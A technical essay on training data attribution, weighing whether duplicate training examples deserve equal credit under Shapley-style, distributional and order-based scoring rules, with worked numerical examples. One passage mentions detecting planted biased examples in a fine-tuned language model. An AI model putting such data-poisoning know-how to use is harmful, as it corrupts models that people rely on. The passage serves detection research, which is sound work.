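Averaging an example's effect over training runs is useful only if the effect is consistent across runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how often it is in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They treated a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that the same data could have produced, so the effect of removing an example is also random.

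They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits from three classes and on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training example, they produced 50 models with it and 50 without it by taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. In one version, the ten runs started from different parameters. In the other, they started from the same parameters but shuffled the training data differently. For each pair of a training and a test example, they tested whether the average change in loss on the test example was distinguishable from zero, given the spread between runs. There were 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

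Each test gives a p-value, which is small when an effect is large relative to the noise. The usual cut-off is 0.05, and p-values from a well-calibrated test on pure noise average about 0.5.

| Model and data | What varied between runs | Mean p-value for leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 |
| Two-layer network, digits | Order of the data | 0.025 |
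| Two-layer network, photographs | Starting parameters | 0.692 |
| Two-layer network, photographs | Order of the data | 0.487 |
| Vision transformer, digits | Order of the data | 0.786 |

With the smallest network and the easiest task, nearly every training image had a consistent effect across shuffles. In the other settings, most effects were indistinguishable from noise. Every experiment with the small networks still had some pairs with a clear effect, but the larger, fine-tuned vision transformer had practically none. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only for pairs whose effect stands out from the noise.

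These figures partly support the case for equal credit, since they confirm that a score from a single run is often mostly luck. But the starting parameters added more noise than the order did, so averaging over orders alone would not give a score that holds on the next run. And where the average effect is indistinguishable from zero, two identical examples tie mainly because neither has a measurable score. The test is also demanding, because its measure of noise includes the difference between unrelated runs. An example could have a definite effect in every run, with the seed held fixed, and still fail.

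Even a well-measured average can hide how much an example's effect varies between training runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by a full point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should delete the first, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second. Their method, f-INE, scores an example by how easily one could tell training with it from training without it. They tested it on a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on data containing planted biased answers about Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages over checkpoints.

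### Attribution to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make the whole distribution the thing to explain. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of final parameters that training on $D$ produces, over random starting parameters and random batches, and let $m$ be some measurement of the model, such as its loss on a test example. The distributional influence of $z$ is the difference between two distributions of that measurement:

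$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(m_{\#}\mu_D \,\|\, m_{\#}\mu_{D \setminus z}\big)$$

Here $m_{\#}\mu_D$ is the distribution of $m$ across models trained on $D$, and $\Delta$ is any suitable measure of the difference between two distributions. It can be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because the batches are random, by the pairing used in the proof above, identical examples have the same distributional influence under every choice of $\Delta$.

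In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A score based on averages would have ranked the second point low. They also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance of a measurement much more than its mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

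Differentiating through every update in a training run shows how the final parameters would change if an example counted for slightly less each time training used it. This calculation takes training order fully into account. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main theorem is that, as training continues, its result converges to the influence function, which ignores order. The loss need not be convex. The main conditions are that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, batches are random throughout, and the run settles quickly enough into a local minimum. The exception is in directions where the loss is flat, because there the history of the run can permanently affect the parameters. In a test on a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training.

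This justifies equal credit much better than an appeal to fairness does. Under the theorem's conditions, two copies have nearly the same effect even within one run, because training returns to both repeatedly and the effect of their order fades. The influence function ignores order, which is a defect for short runs but correct under these conditions. A language model that sees most of its data only once does not come close to meeting them, so the effect of order does not fade.

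The distributional view also changes how to interpret the failures of leave-one-out. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute them to noise rather than a flaw in the method. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of models only slightly, so it takes many runs to detect the change. If an example's average effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it for the effect to reach twice its standard error. Training a large language model that many times is prohibitively expensive.

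### Whether an average answers the right question

Many people who ask about training data are asking about one particular model. If a deployed chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its developer may want to know which examples led to it, rather than what would have happened on average across models that were never trained. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make this objection in *MAGIC* and propose attribution for a single model, which fixes the starting parameters and data order and changes only the data. In the three-step run, the test loss fell by 0.430. The order-averaged credits add up to 0.401, a reduction that none of the possible orders produces.

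Fixing the seed also makes it possible to predict accurately how removing examples will change the model's loss. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training run. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained with everything else fixed, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods.

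There are three replies to this. Nguyen and colleagues argue that even if the deployed model is fixed, the model that would have existed without the example is not, because retraining could have gone many ways. This is a reasonable objection when nobody recorded the seed and the order, but with a full record one can rerun the same training with the example's weight set to zero, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. Ilyas and Engstrom themselves offer a more conciliatory reply, which is that anyone who wants the average can still get it by averaging accurate single-model scores over seeds. The third reply is practical. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that MAGIC's calculation overflowed over the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. Even with a correction for this, its scores had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100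 steps in a 152-million-parameter model. An exact answer about one model may therefore be out of reach for a long run, but the average would still answer a different question.

A different objection applies when the training order was deliberate. Suppose a developer trains on general web text first and on carefully chosen documents last, and each part contains a copy of the same document. Averaging over all possible orders would then describe a procedure that the developer never used and had reasons to avoid.

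One reply is to average only over what was random, which is the starting parameters and the shuffle within each part. The proof requires only that swapping the two copies leaves the probability of the order unchanged, so it now guarantees equal credit only for copies within the same part. Someone who wants equal pay for both copies can answer that the developer, not the supplier, chose the placement, so any extra value from good placement belongs to the developer. That is a reasonable principle for a contract, but it rests on who made the decision and no longer on the argument from luck.

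## The case that each use of an example earns its own credit

People who defend unequal credit want to explain one finished model, which came from one run in one order, whereas averaging over orders suits someone who wants to understand a training procedure. They treat each use of an example as a separate contributor. In the two-step run, A and B have the same content, but A moved the parameter from 0 to 0.5 and B moved it from 0.5 to 0.75, so they acted on different models and had different effects. The symmetry axiom requires equal credit only for interchangeable contributors, so on this view unequal scores for A and B don't violate it.

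### Why the occurrence is the unit

Rege (2026) states most directly, in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, that credit should attach to a "realized occurrence" and not to the identity of an example. Rege studies adaptive learning, in which the model's behaviour affects the data it receives next. The main case is reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. There, an early copy of an example can change which examples arrive afterwards, so it may affect training far more than a late copy.

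In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, the model's behavior doesn't affect which examples come later. So an early and a late copy of the same example differ only in the parameters they act on and in the training that follows them. Wang and colleagues think these differences are enough to justify different credit. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, they count it as an advantage of the removal effect that identical examples can get different scores at different stages of training.

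Part of the case concerns what data can explain at all. Let $f(S)$ be the test loss of a model trained on the subset $S$, which is random because the shuffle and the starting parameters are random. Let $\hat f(S)$ be a prediction of it from the choice of data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S) - f(S))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(S)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(f(S)\big)$$

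A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the spread between runs. Fixing the training order and the starting parameters removes the second term, so every remaining difference between models is due to the data. A defender of equal credit would call the second term luck and average over runs to remove it. Someone who favors separate credit for each use would reply that the shuffle helped produce this particular model, so an explanation of the model should include it.

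There is also evidence that an example has no single value for a score to recover. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated retraining-based Shapley values for the same data and network, once with plain SGD and once with Adam, which scales each update using running averages of past gradients. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since such estimates also vary between repeats with the same optimiser.

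*MathaMAGICal* compared the scores of individual blocks of training text across runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, even though the scores predicted the effect of removing data well within short stretches of their own run. This fits the view that credit belongs to each occurrence of an example. The scores would therefore be almost no help in choosing individual blocks for the next model. Patterns across kinds of data did carry over between runs. For instance, the share of worked examples and bare arithmetic facts was more than twice as high in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the whole corpus.

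### How In-Run Data Shapley works

Arguing that the axiom doesn't apply requires a utility function in which the two copies differ. *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, by Wang and colleagues, provides one. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats each update as a small game and adds up the results.

At step $t$, the players are the examples in the batch $B_t$. The utility of a subset $S$ is the amount by which the test loss would have fallen at that step if the update had used only the members of $S$:

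$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell\Big(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S \cap B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; z'\Big)$$

Whatever the subset, the update starts from $\theta_t$, the parameters that the real run had reached by then with all its data. An example outside the batch changes nothing at this step, so the null player axiom gives it zero. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign of every score.)

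The utility for the whole run is the sum of the utilities at each step, $U(S) = \sum_t U^{(t)}(S)$. By the linearity axiom, an example's Shapley value for the run is the sum of its Shapley values at each step. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values of all the examples add up to the actual fall in test loss.

If every batch contains one example, each small game has one player, and that example is credited with the entire loss change. In-Run Data Shapley is then the same as TracInIdeal. Exact calculation is harder for larger batches because it requires the utility of every subset, and a batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets. Wang and colleagues avoid this by approximating the loss change at each step.

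To first order, the loss change is a sum with one term for each example:

$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S \cap B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

An example adds the same amount regardless of which others have already joined, so averaging over the orders of joining leaves that amount unchanged. Its Shapley value is its own term, $\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$. Summing this term over the steps that use $z$ gives exactly the TracIn score. TracIn, which seemed to break the symmetry axiom, therefore gives Shapley values and satisfies all four axioms in the game that this approximation defines.

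The second-order version also takes account of the curvature of the test loss. Let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the test loss at $\theta_t$. The Shapley value of $z$ at step $t$ becomes

$$\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_j)$$

The new term measures how much $z$ overlaps with the rest of its batch. The interaction between two examples takes effect only when the second one joins. Each is second in half the orders, so the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them. If the batch contains several copies of $z$ and the test loss curves upwards along their gradient, the sum grows and each copy's credit falls.

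Suppose A and B are in the same batch at $w = 0$, with the usual learning rate of 0.5. Each has a gradient of −1, so together they move $w$ to 1, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0. To first order, each copy scores 0.5, so their total is twice the actual fall. The second-order term subtracts 0.25 from each score. The two scores of 0.25 then add up to exactly the actual fall, because the test loss is quadratic. If A had been alone in the batch, it would have scored 0.375.

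This discount is usually small in practice because it depends on the square of the learning rate. On GPT-2, the first-order scores were fairly accurate without it, and Wang and colleagues found that including it brought the error below 4%. The discount also applies only to copies in the same batch, because the sum in the formula covers only that batch, although Wang and colleagues write that an example's contribution decreases if the training set contains many copies of it. An earlier copy affects a later one's score by changing the parameters, but a later copy cannot affect an earlier one's score, so A scores 0.375 in the two-step run whether or not B follows it.

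The first-order scores take very little computation. In one layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input, $a$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, $b$. For simple inputs, the dot product of two such gradients is $(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)$. The program can therefore use vectors that training already computes, without building a separate full gradient for each example. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 processed 76.2 training examples per second in ordinary training, 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores. Building each gradient separately cut the speed to 4.2. Unlike TracInCP, these scores don't require the user to choose checkpoints, but the user must still pick the test examples before training starts.

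### Copies in the same batch

In-Run Data Shapley guarantees equal credit to identical examples that share a batch. Let $i$ and $j$ be two such copies at step $t$, and let $S$ be any subset of the batch that contains neither. Both copies have the same gradient at $\theta_t$, so adding either one to $S$ produces the same parameters, and $U^{(t)}(S \cup \{i\}) = U^{(t)}(S \cup \{j\})$. The symmetry axiom therefore requires that they receive equal credit at that step. This holds for the exact scores and for both approximations.

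The proof requires equal gradients, and identical examples don't always produce them. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, usually a different part for each example. Wang and colleagues note that the utility can include this kind of randomness. Two copies in the same batch would then have different gradients and could get different scores.

If the copies are in different batches, the proof fails at its first step, because their gradients come from different parameters.

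### Which game the copies are playing

Whether A and B are interchangeable depends on the utility function, and more than one utility can describe a particular run. Besides the single-run utility, another comes from retraining on each subset from the same starting parameters, keeping the examples in their original order and skipping any that are missing. Ilyas and Engstrom study this kind of retraining in their work on single-model attribution, but they use it to predict the effect of removing data and do not compute Shapley values. The table compares the two utilities, each measured as a fall in test loss.

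| Run | Subset | Single-run utility | Utility after retraining in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | A | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two-step | B | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| Two-step | A, B | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Three-step | A | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Three-step | C | −0.156 | 0 |
| Three-step | B | 0.211 | 0.375 |
| Three-step | A, C | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Three-step | A, B | 0.586 | 0.469 |
| Three-step | C, B | 0.055 | 0.375 |
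| Three-step | A, C, B | 0.430 | 0.430 |

In the single-run game of the two-step run, A alone is worth 0.375 and B alone 0.094. They are not interchangeable, so TracInIdeal correctly gives them different scores. In the game that retrains in the same order, each copy alone is worth 0.375, because each would move the parameter from 0 to 0.5 if the other were missing. The copies are therefore interchangeable, with Shapley values of 0.234 each, and TracInIdeal's scores of 0.375 and 0.094 break the symmetry axiom for this game.

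The tie depends on the constant learning rate. Suppose the learning rate were 0.5 at the first step and 0.25 at the second, and each copy stayed at its own step when the other was removed. A alone would still be worth 0.375, but B alone would be worth only 0.219. Their Shapley values would be 0.293 and 0.137. Real runs nearly always vary the learning rate, so strict interchangeability must be rare even under retraining. But TracInIdeal would give A 0.375 and B 0.055, a ratio of almost seven to one, compared with about two to one under retraining.

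In the three-step run, the copies A and B are not interchangeable in either game. Under retraining, A and C together are worth 0.219, because C comes after A and undoes half of A's effect. C and B together are worth 0.375, because C comes first and has nothing to undo. Retraining gives Shapley values of 0.195 for A, 0.273 for B and −0.039 for C, while TracInIdeal gives 0.375, 0.211 and −0.156. TracInIdeal therefore gives more credit to the early copy, whereas retraining gives more to the late one.

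So one can agree that credit should describe a single run and still reject TracIn's scores. Both games keep the real run's order and starting parameters, but they differ in what happens after an example is removed. Deciding to credit each occurrence separately doesn't settle which game to use.

### How much the axiom still rules out

One objection is that the symmetry axiom constrains very little if it applies only to copies used at exactly the same time. Suppose a dataset has a million examples and each batch contains 1,000. A random shuffle puts two given copies in the same batch about once in a thousand epochs, and in the other epochs the axiom would not require equal credit for them.

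The problem is worse with one example per batch, or under the first-order approximation. A subset is then worth the sum of its members' scores, so an example always adds exactly its own score. Two examples are therefore interchangeable if and only if their scores are equal, which reduces the axiom to the tautology that examples with equal scores have equal scores.

Any list of scores can pass this test, because if we define the utility of a subset as the sum of its members' scores, those scores are the Shapley values of the resulting game. A developer could count every odd-numbered step ten times and still satisfy all four axioms in a suitably weighted game. The scores would no longer add up to the real fall in test loss, which is a good reason to reject them, but they wouldn't violate symmetry. So the fact that TracIn's scores are Shapley values is little reason to use them unless there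 is some other reason to care about the utility function.

A defender can answer that the axiom has only ever required equal credit for interchangeable examples, and that the case for equal credit also depends on a choice of utility. Two copies receive equal credit in an order-averaged game because the choice to average over orders makes them interchangeable. I think this reply is right, but it shows only that neither side can win the argument by citing the axiom, since each side's choice of utility already determines whether the copies receive equal credit.

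### Parameters that a subset could not have reached

The other objection is more specific to In-Run Data Shapley. When A is left out, the single-run utility removes A's update from the total but keeps the parameters that update produced. In the two-step run, B alone is worth 0.094 because the calculation starts B's update from $w = 0.5$. Only A could have moved the parameter there, so without A, B should start from 0.

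In the three-step run, the single-run utility of A and B together is 0.586, but the test loss started at only 0.5. No model trained on A and B could reduce the loss by more than that. The total is too high because B gets credit for repairing damage done by C, even though the subset doesn't contain C. Wang and colleagues describe the summed utility as the loss change over the run if training had used only the subset. That is correct for a single step, but over several steps there may be no run that matches the total.

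With Adam, even more has to stay fixed, because its running averages include the gradients of examples outside the subset. To get a workable formula, Ding and colleagues have to define each step's utility with this history held fixed.

The best defence is to drop the claim about subsets across the whole run. Wang and colleagues also call their method a "contribution accountant", and that description is easier to defend. At each step the model had the parameters $\theta_t$, and what each member of the batch added to that update is well defined. The sum records the loss changes that took place, so it needs no imaginary run on B alone. But it doesn't measure how much the final model depends on an example. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Wang co-wrote, measures the error of such methods against the removal effect. That effect includes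 the changes that removing an example causes in the rest of the run.

In adaptive learning, replaying the rest of the run with the same data may hold too much fixed, because the altered model might have collected different data. Rege therefore distinguishes between replaying the same later data and letting the altered model collect new data. In a two-round problem where a learner chooses between two options with unknown rewards, Rege proves that an occurrence can have a negative effect by the first measure and a positive effect by the second, so the choice of what to hold fixed can decide whether the occurrence deserves credit or blame. When the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying both options, the gap between the two measures shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate.

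### One model or the whole procedure

Wang and colleagues prefer credit within one run because it takes less computation, is more relevant to the deployed model and is more stable. Retraining a large model on many subsets is infeasible. Like Ilyas and Engstrom, they are concerned with the deployed model, and they argue that credit within its run helps with debugging it. Retraining-based Shapley values average over models trained on other subsets, many of them tiny, and these models may behave quite differently from the deployed one. This objection applies equally to Shapley values from retraining in a fixed order.

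Wang and colleagues warn that retraining-based estimates may themselves violate the fairness axioms, because random training makes them noisy. Two identical examples that should get equal credit could get different estimates by chance. In-Run scores don't have this noise, because the utility includes the actual batches. But they are stable only for a given run. A new shuffle would produce different scores, as K and Søgaard found for TracInIdeal.

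Scores from one run can still be useful for the next. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. When they removed these texts and trained again, the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of *MathaMAGICal*, because dropping a sixth of a corpus requires only a rough idea of which texts are bad, not a reliable ranking of single blocks. It also doesn't show that a good score must take order into account. Influence functions, which ignore order, also found data whose removal sped up training, though they did slightly worse.

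Crediting each use separately is harder to justify when the credit determines payment. Wang and colleagues give fair compensation for data owners as one motive for their work, and a company does earn its money from a particular model. But if two suppliers sell the same example, which of them earns more still depends on the shuffle. Crediting each use explains why their scores differ, but it doesn't show that either supplier deserves the extra money. A contract could avoid this by paying each supplier the expected score before the training order is drawn.

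Wang and colleagues still recommend retraining-based Shapley values for some purposes. Retraining works with any learning algorithm, whereas In-Run Data Shapley needs one that learns through a series of updates. Retraining is also simpler to implement because it doesn't require changes to the training code. They recommend it most for measuring what data contributes to a learning process in general. Someone deciding what data to buy for a model that doesn't exist yet needs this general measure, because there is no run to explain.

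## The case for replacing symmetry with a rule that follows the order of arrival

Supporters of a third position give up the symmetry axiom. They hold that two contributors can be interchangeable in the axiom's exact sense and still deserve different credit because one came first. In the two-step run, for example, A and B are interchangeable under retraining in the original order, and each has a Shapley value of 0.234. A rule that follows the order of arrival instead credits A with the 0.375 it added to an untrained model, and B with the 0.094 it added to a model already trained on A.

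The Shapley value gives every order of joining equal weight. If some orders get more weight than others, the result is a random order value. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts Robert Weber's theorem that a score is a random order value if and only if it satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity. Monotonicity rules out negative scores in games where adding a contributor never lowers the utility. Anyone who drops symmetry but keeps the other axioms therefore has to choose how much weight each order gets and justify the choice.

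### Weighted Shapley values and ordered classes

Shapley himself proposed a weighted version of his value. As Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022) explain, each contributor has a positive weight, and a group's members share its dividend in proportion to their weights. The dividend is the part of the group's utility that its smaller subgroups don't account for.

A larger weight lowers a contributor's score when another contributor can replace it. In the earlier example with two copies, $a$ and $a'$, having at least one copy is worth 6. Each copy alone has a dividend of 6, and the pair has a dividend of −6 because together they are worth 6, not 12. If $a$ has weight 2 and $a'$ has weight 1, $a$ is assigned two thirds of the −6 and scores $6 - 4 = 2$, while $a'$ scores 4. A larger weight raises the score when contributors need each other. If the two were worth 6 together and nothing apart,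 $a$ would score 4 and $a'$ would score 2.

Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, added an ordered partition, which sorts the contributors into classes. Everyone in an earlier class joins before anyone in a later one. Within a class, we can build the order from the back, by drawing the last to join with probability proportional to its weight $\lambda$, then the second to last from those that remain, and so on. An order $\pi$ that respects the classes has probability

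$$p_\pi = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_{\pi_k}}{\sum_{j \in M_k} \lambda_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th contributor to join and $M_k$ contains those of the first $k$ who belong to the latest class among them. All other orders have probability zero. In the example, $a$ joins after $a'$ two thirds of the time, so it earns the 6 only one time in three and scores 2, as before.

Another axiom has to replace symmetry if the score is to be unique. Nowak and Radzik proposed one in 1995 that concerns mutually dependent contributors, who add nothing unless both are present:

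$$U(S \cup \{i\}) = U(S) = U(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq D \setminus \{i, j\}$$

Symmetry would give $i$ and $j$ equal scores. The new axiom requires their scores to be proportional to their weights if they are in the same class. If $i$ is in an earlier class than $j$, the axiom gives $i$ a score of zero, because $i$ always joins before $j$ and adds nothing without $j$. *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values* considers a weaker replacement, which requires only that mutually dependent contributors have scores with the same sign, but ordered classes don't guarantee this either.

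Two copies of a training example are usually not mutually dependent, because each is useful without the other. Their scores follow from the new axiom together with efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom.

### Asymmetric Data Shapley

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, applied ordered classes to training data, with equal weights inside each class. Let $D_1, \dots, D_m$ be the classes in order, and let $E_k$ be all the data in the classes before $D_k$. An example $z$ in $D_k$ scores

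$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{S \subseteq D_k \setminus \{z\}} \binom{|D_k|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[\, U(E_k \cup S \cup \{z\}) - U(E_k \cup S) \,\right]$$

This is the ordinary Shapley value of $z$ among the members of its own class, with all earlier classes already in the training set. If there is only one class, it is the ordinary Shapley value. If every class has one member, each example's credit is the value it added when it arrived. The user chooses the classes, which might be original data followed by synthetic data, or one class per month.

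The scores also satisfy class-wise efficiency:

$$\sum_{z \in D_k} \phi_z = U(E_k \cup D_k) - U(E_k)$$

In every permitted order, the members of $D_k$ join one after another, immediately after $E_k$. When we add up their marginal contributions, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of $E_k \cup D_k$ minus the utility of $E_k$. This difference is the same for every permitted order, so it is also the average. Later arrivals cannot change the total for an earlier class.

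*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further, but its version of the replacement axiom covers every interchangeable pair. An original would then get zero credit whenever a later class contains its copy. This contradicts the paper's own formula, so the 2024 wording, which covers only mutually dependent pairs, is correct.

### The argument from duplication

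The main argument for dropping symmetry concerns a data packager, who collects other people's data and sells the trained model. Suppose the packager adds a set $D'$ that contains one copy of every example in $D$. Suppose also that the learner ignores the order of its data and always finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. The packager's share then follows in four steps:

1. Because the learner ignores order, each original is interchangeable with its copy, and symmetry requires equal scores.
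2. Summing over all such pairs, the originals and the copies have equal totals. By efficiency, each total is half of $U(D \cup D') - U(\emptyset)$.
3. Doubling every example leaves the average loss unchanged at every setting of the parameters. The learner therefore produces the same model, and $U(D \cup D') = U(D)$.
4. The copies therefore receive $\tfrac{1}{2}[U(D) - U(\emptyset)]$, which is half of what the originals would have earned on their own.

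Under symmetry, a packager who copied everything twice would get two thirds of the credit. If the originals $D$ form the first class and the copies $D'$ form the second, class-wise efficiency gives the originals their full value and the copies $U(D \cup D') - U(D)$, which is zero.

SGD doesn't fit the proof's assumptions. Its result can depend on the order of the data, so step 1 may fail. Doubling the data also doubles the number of updates in each epoch, so step 3 fails if training stops early. The second copy in the two-step run was worth 0.094 on arrival because the model had not finished learning from the first.

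Even so, the argument is reasonable about payment, since most people would object if a packager earned as much as the authors whose work it copied. But it concerns the order in which people created the data. Training order doesn't affect the learner in the proof, so the argument can't show that credit should depend on when the model trained on an example.

### Experiments on augmented and sequential data

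In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested the method on census records, handwritten digits and characters from many alphabets, with synthetic examples added to each dataset. The synthetic examples included digits they had slightly rotated or shifted, and characters from an image generator. In the 2024 version, the digit set had 500 original and 500 synthetic images, and the character set had 100 of each. They ranked the synthetic examples by each scoring method, removed up to 30% of them from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. They also ran the test in reverse, adding synthetic examples to the original data.

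Averaged over ten random seeds, removing the lowest-ranked examples raised accuracy more under the asymmetric scores than under ordinary Data Shapley or leave-one-out, and removing the highest-ranked ones lowered it more. But the test keeps all the original data in place, which is the situation the asymmetric score measures, whereas ordinary Data Shapley also averages over training sets that contain few originals. The result is a good reason to match the score to the decision, but it isn't evidence about training order, because the models were nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, for which the order of the data should make little or no difference.

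They also simulated the packager, using handwritten digits and a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training examples. Under ordinary Data Shapley, the packager's share grew with each round of copying. Under the asymmetric rule, the authors' total barely changed, and the copies received a small positive credit because duplicates slightly affect the vote.

The 2024 paper has the more informative test for data that arrive over time. Zheng and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether hourly traffic on a Minnesota motorway would exceed 3,500 vehicles. They started with 523 observations from July 2013, scored 455 from August, and added them in order of score. The asymmetric ranking raised accuracy the most, ahead of ordinary Data Shapley and leave-one-out, and accuracy peaked once the top tenth of the August data had been added. The same pattern held for September.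 This test again holds the earlier data fixed and measures what the new data add.

Two of the 2025 experiments involve models that learn in sequence. One used federated learning, in which contributors train a shared model in rounds without handing over their data. Thirty contributors held 120 digit images each, and half of the contributors had mostly wrong labels. Six took part in each of five rounds, and choosing the best three or four by asymmetric score gave higher accuracy than choosing by leave-one-out score or at random. The other experiment fine-tuned four language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict product ratings. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer chose one of three datasets, which were 30%, 60% and 90% noise. Over 15 runs, choosing by asymmetric score led to lower error than choosing by leave-one-out score or at random.

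Neither experiment compares the method with ordinary Data Shapley, which would have required too much retraining in the federated setting. In the selection tests, candidates compete only with others in the same round, where the asymmetric rule is symmetric. The results favour Shapley averaging over leave-one-out, but the experiments don't test whether data from different rounds should get different credit.

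### TracIn as a marginal contribution in order of arrival

TracInIdeal is a special case of Asymmetric Data Shapley when training makes one pass with one example per step. This follows from the definitions. Put each example in a class of its own, in the order of training, and let $E_t$ be the examples used before step $t$. Let utility be the fall in test loss after training on a subset in the original order. Training on $E_t$ alone is the same as stopping the real run at step $t$, so it ends at $\theta_t$. The score of $z_t$ is therefore

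$$U(E_t \cup \{z_t\}) - U(E_t) = \ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z')$$

which is its TracInIdeal score. In the three-step run, A alone is worth 0.375, A and C are worth 0.219, and all three are worth 0.430. The successive differences are 0.375, −0.156 and 0.211, the TracInIdeal scores of A, C and B. The Shapley values for the same utility were 0.195, −0.039 and 0.273. People can thus agree on the utility and still disagree about which copy deserves more.

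For larger batches, make each batch a class. If $S$ is part of the batch $B_t$, training on everything before step $t$ and then updating with $S$ alone gives

$$U(E_t \cup S) - U(E_t) = U^{(t)}(S)$$

where $U^{(t)}$ is the per-step utility that Wang and colleagues use. (This assumes that leaving an example out of a batch removes its gradient and changes nothing else.) The asymmetric rule takes the Shapley value within each class, so it gives exactly the In-Run Data Shapley score before any approximation. These scores keep symmetry within a step and give it up between steps.

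This derivation also avoids using parameters that a subset could not have reached. B's score is now the difference between two models that the run produced, one before B and one after, so it no longer depends on a hypothetical run in which B trains alone from $w = 0.5$.

Zheng and colleagues note a similar match in federated learning, where an existing method that scores each round from the current shared model gives the same scores as theirs. They also show that identical data in different rounds generally gets different scores, and they call this a violation of symmetry. Different scores violate symmetry only if the copies are interchangeable, which they are in the two-step run under retraining but not in the three-step run.

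The match with TracInIdeal fails when training makes several passes, because an example then has no single place in the order. When the two-step run made a second pass with B first, TracInIdeal gave A 0.381 and B 0.117. Now treat A and B as the contributors. If A joins first, it gets credit for both of its updates, 0.469, and B gets the remaining 0.029. If B joins first, B gets 0.469 and A gets 0.029. Neither order matches the TracInIdeal scores.

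We can restore the match by treating each occurrence of an example as a separate contributor and adding up the scores of its occurrences. Zheng and colleagues do the same for contributors who take part in several rounds. But the total then no longer measures the effect of adding the example to the dataset, since adding or removing an example changes all its occurrences together.

### Games in which the order of joining changes a group's worth

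An ordinary utility function gives each subset one value, so order can enter only through the averaging that produces the score. *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) defines games in which the same group can have a different worth for each order in which its members join. This suits SGD well, because the order of training examples can change the result. In the three-step run, training on A and then C lowers the test loss by 0.219, while training on C and then A lowers it by 0.375.

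Let $\nu(T)$ be the worth of an ordered group $T$. A newcomer's marginal contribution now depends on where it goes in the order. Nowak and Radzik place it last, which *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) calls perhaps the most natural assumption. Their value averages the result over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_\pi \left[\, \nu(P_\pi(i), i) - \nu(P_\pi(i)) \,\right]$$

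where $P_\pi(i)$ lists the contributors before $i$ in order. Sánchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, proposed another value, which averages over every place where the newcomer could go, including places before or between the existing members.

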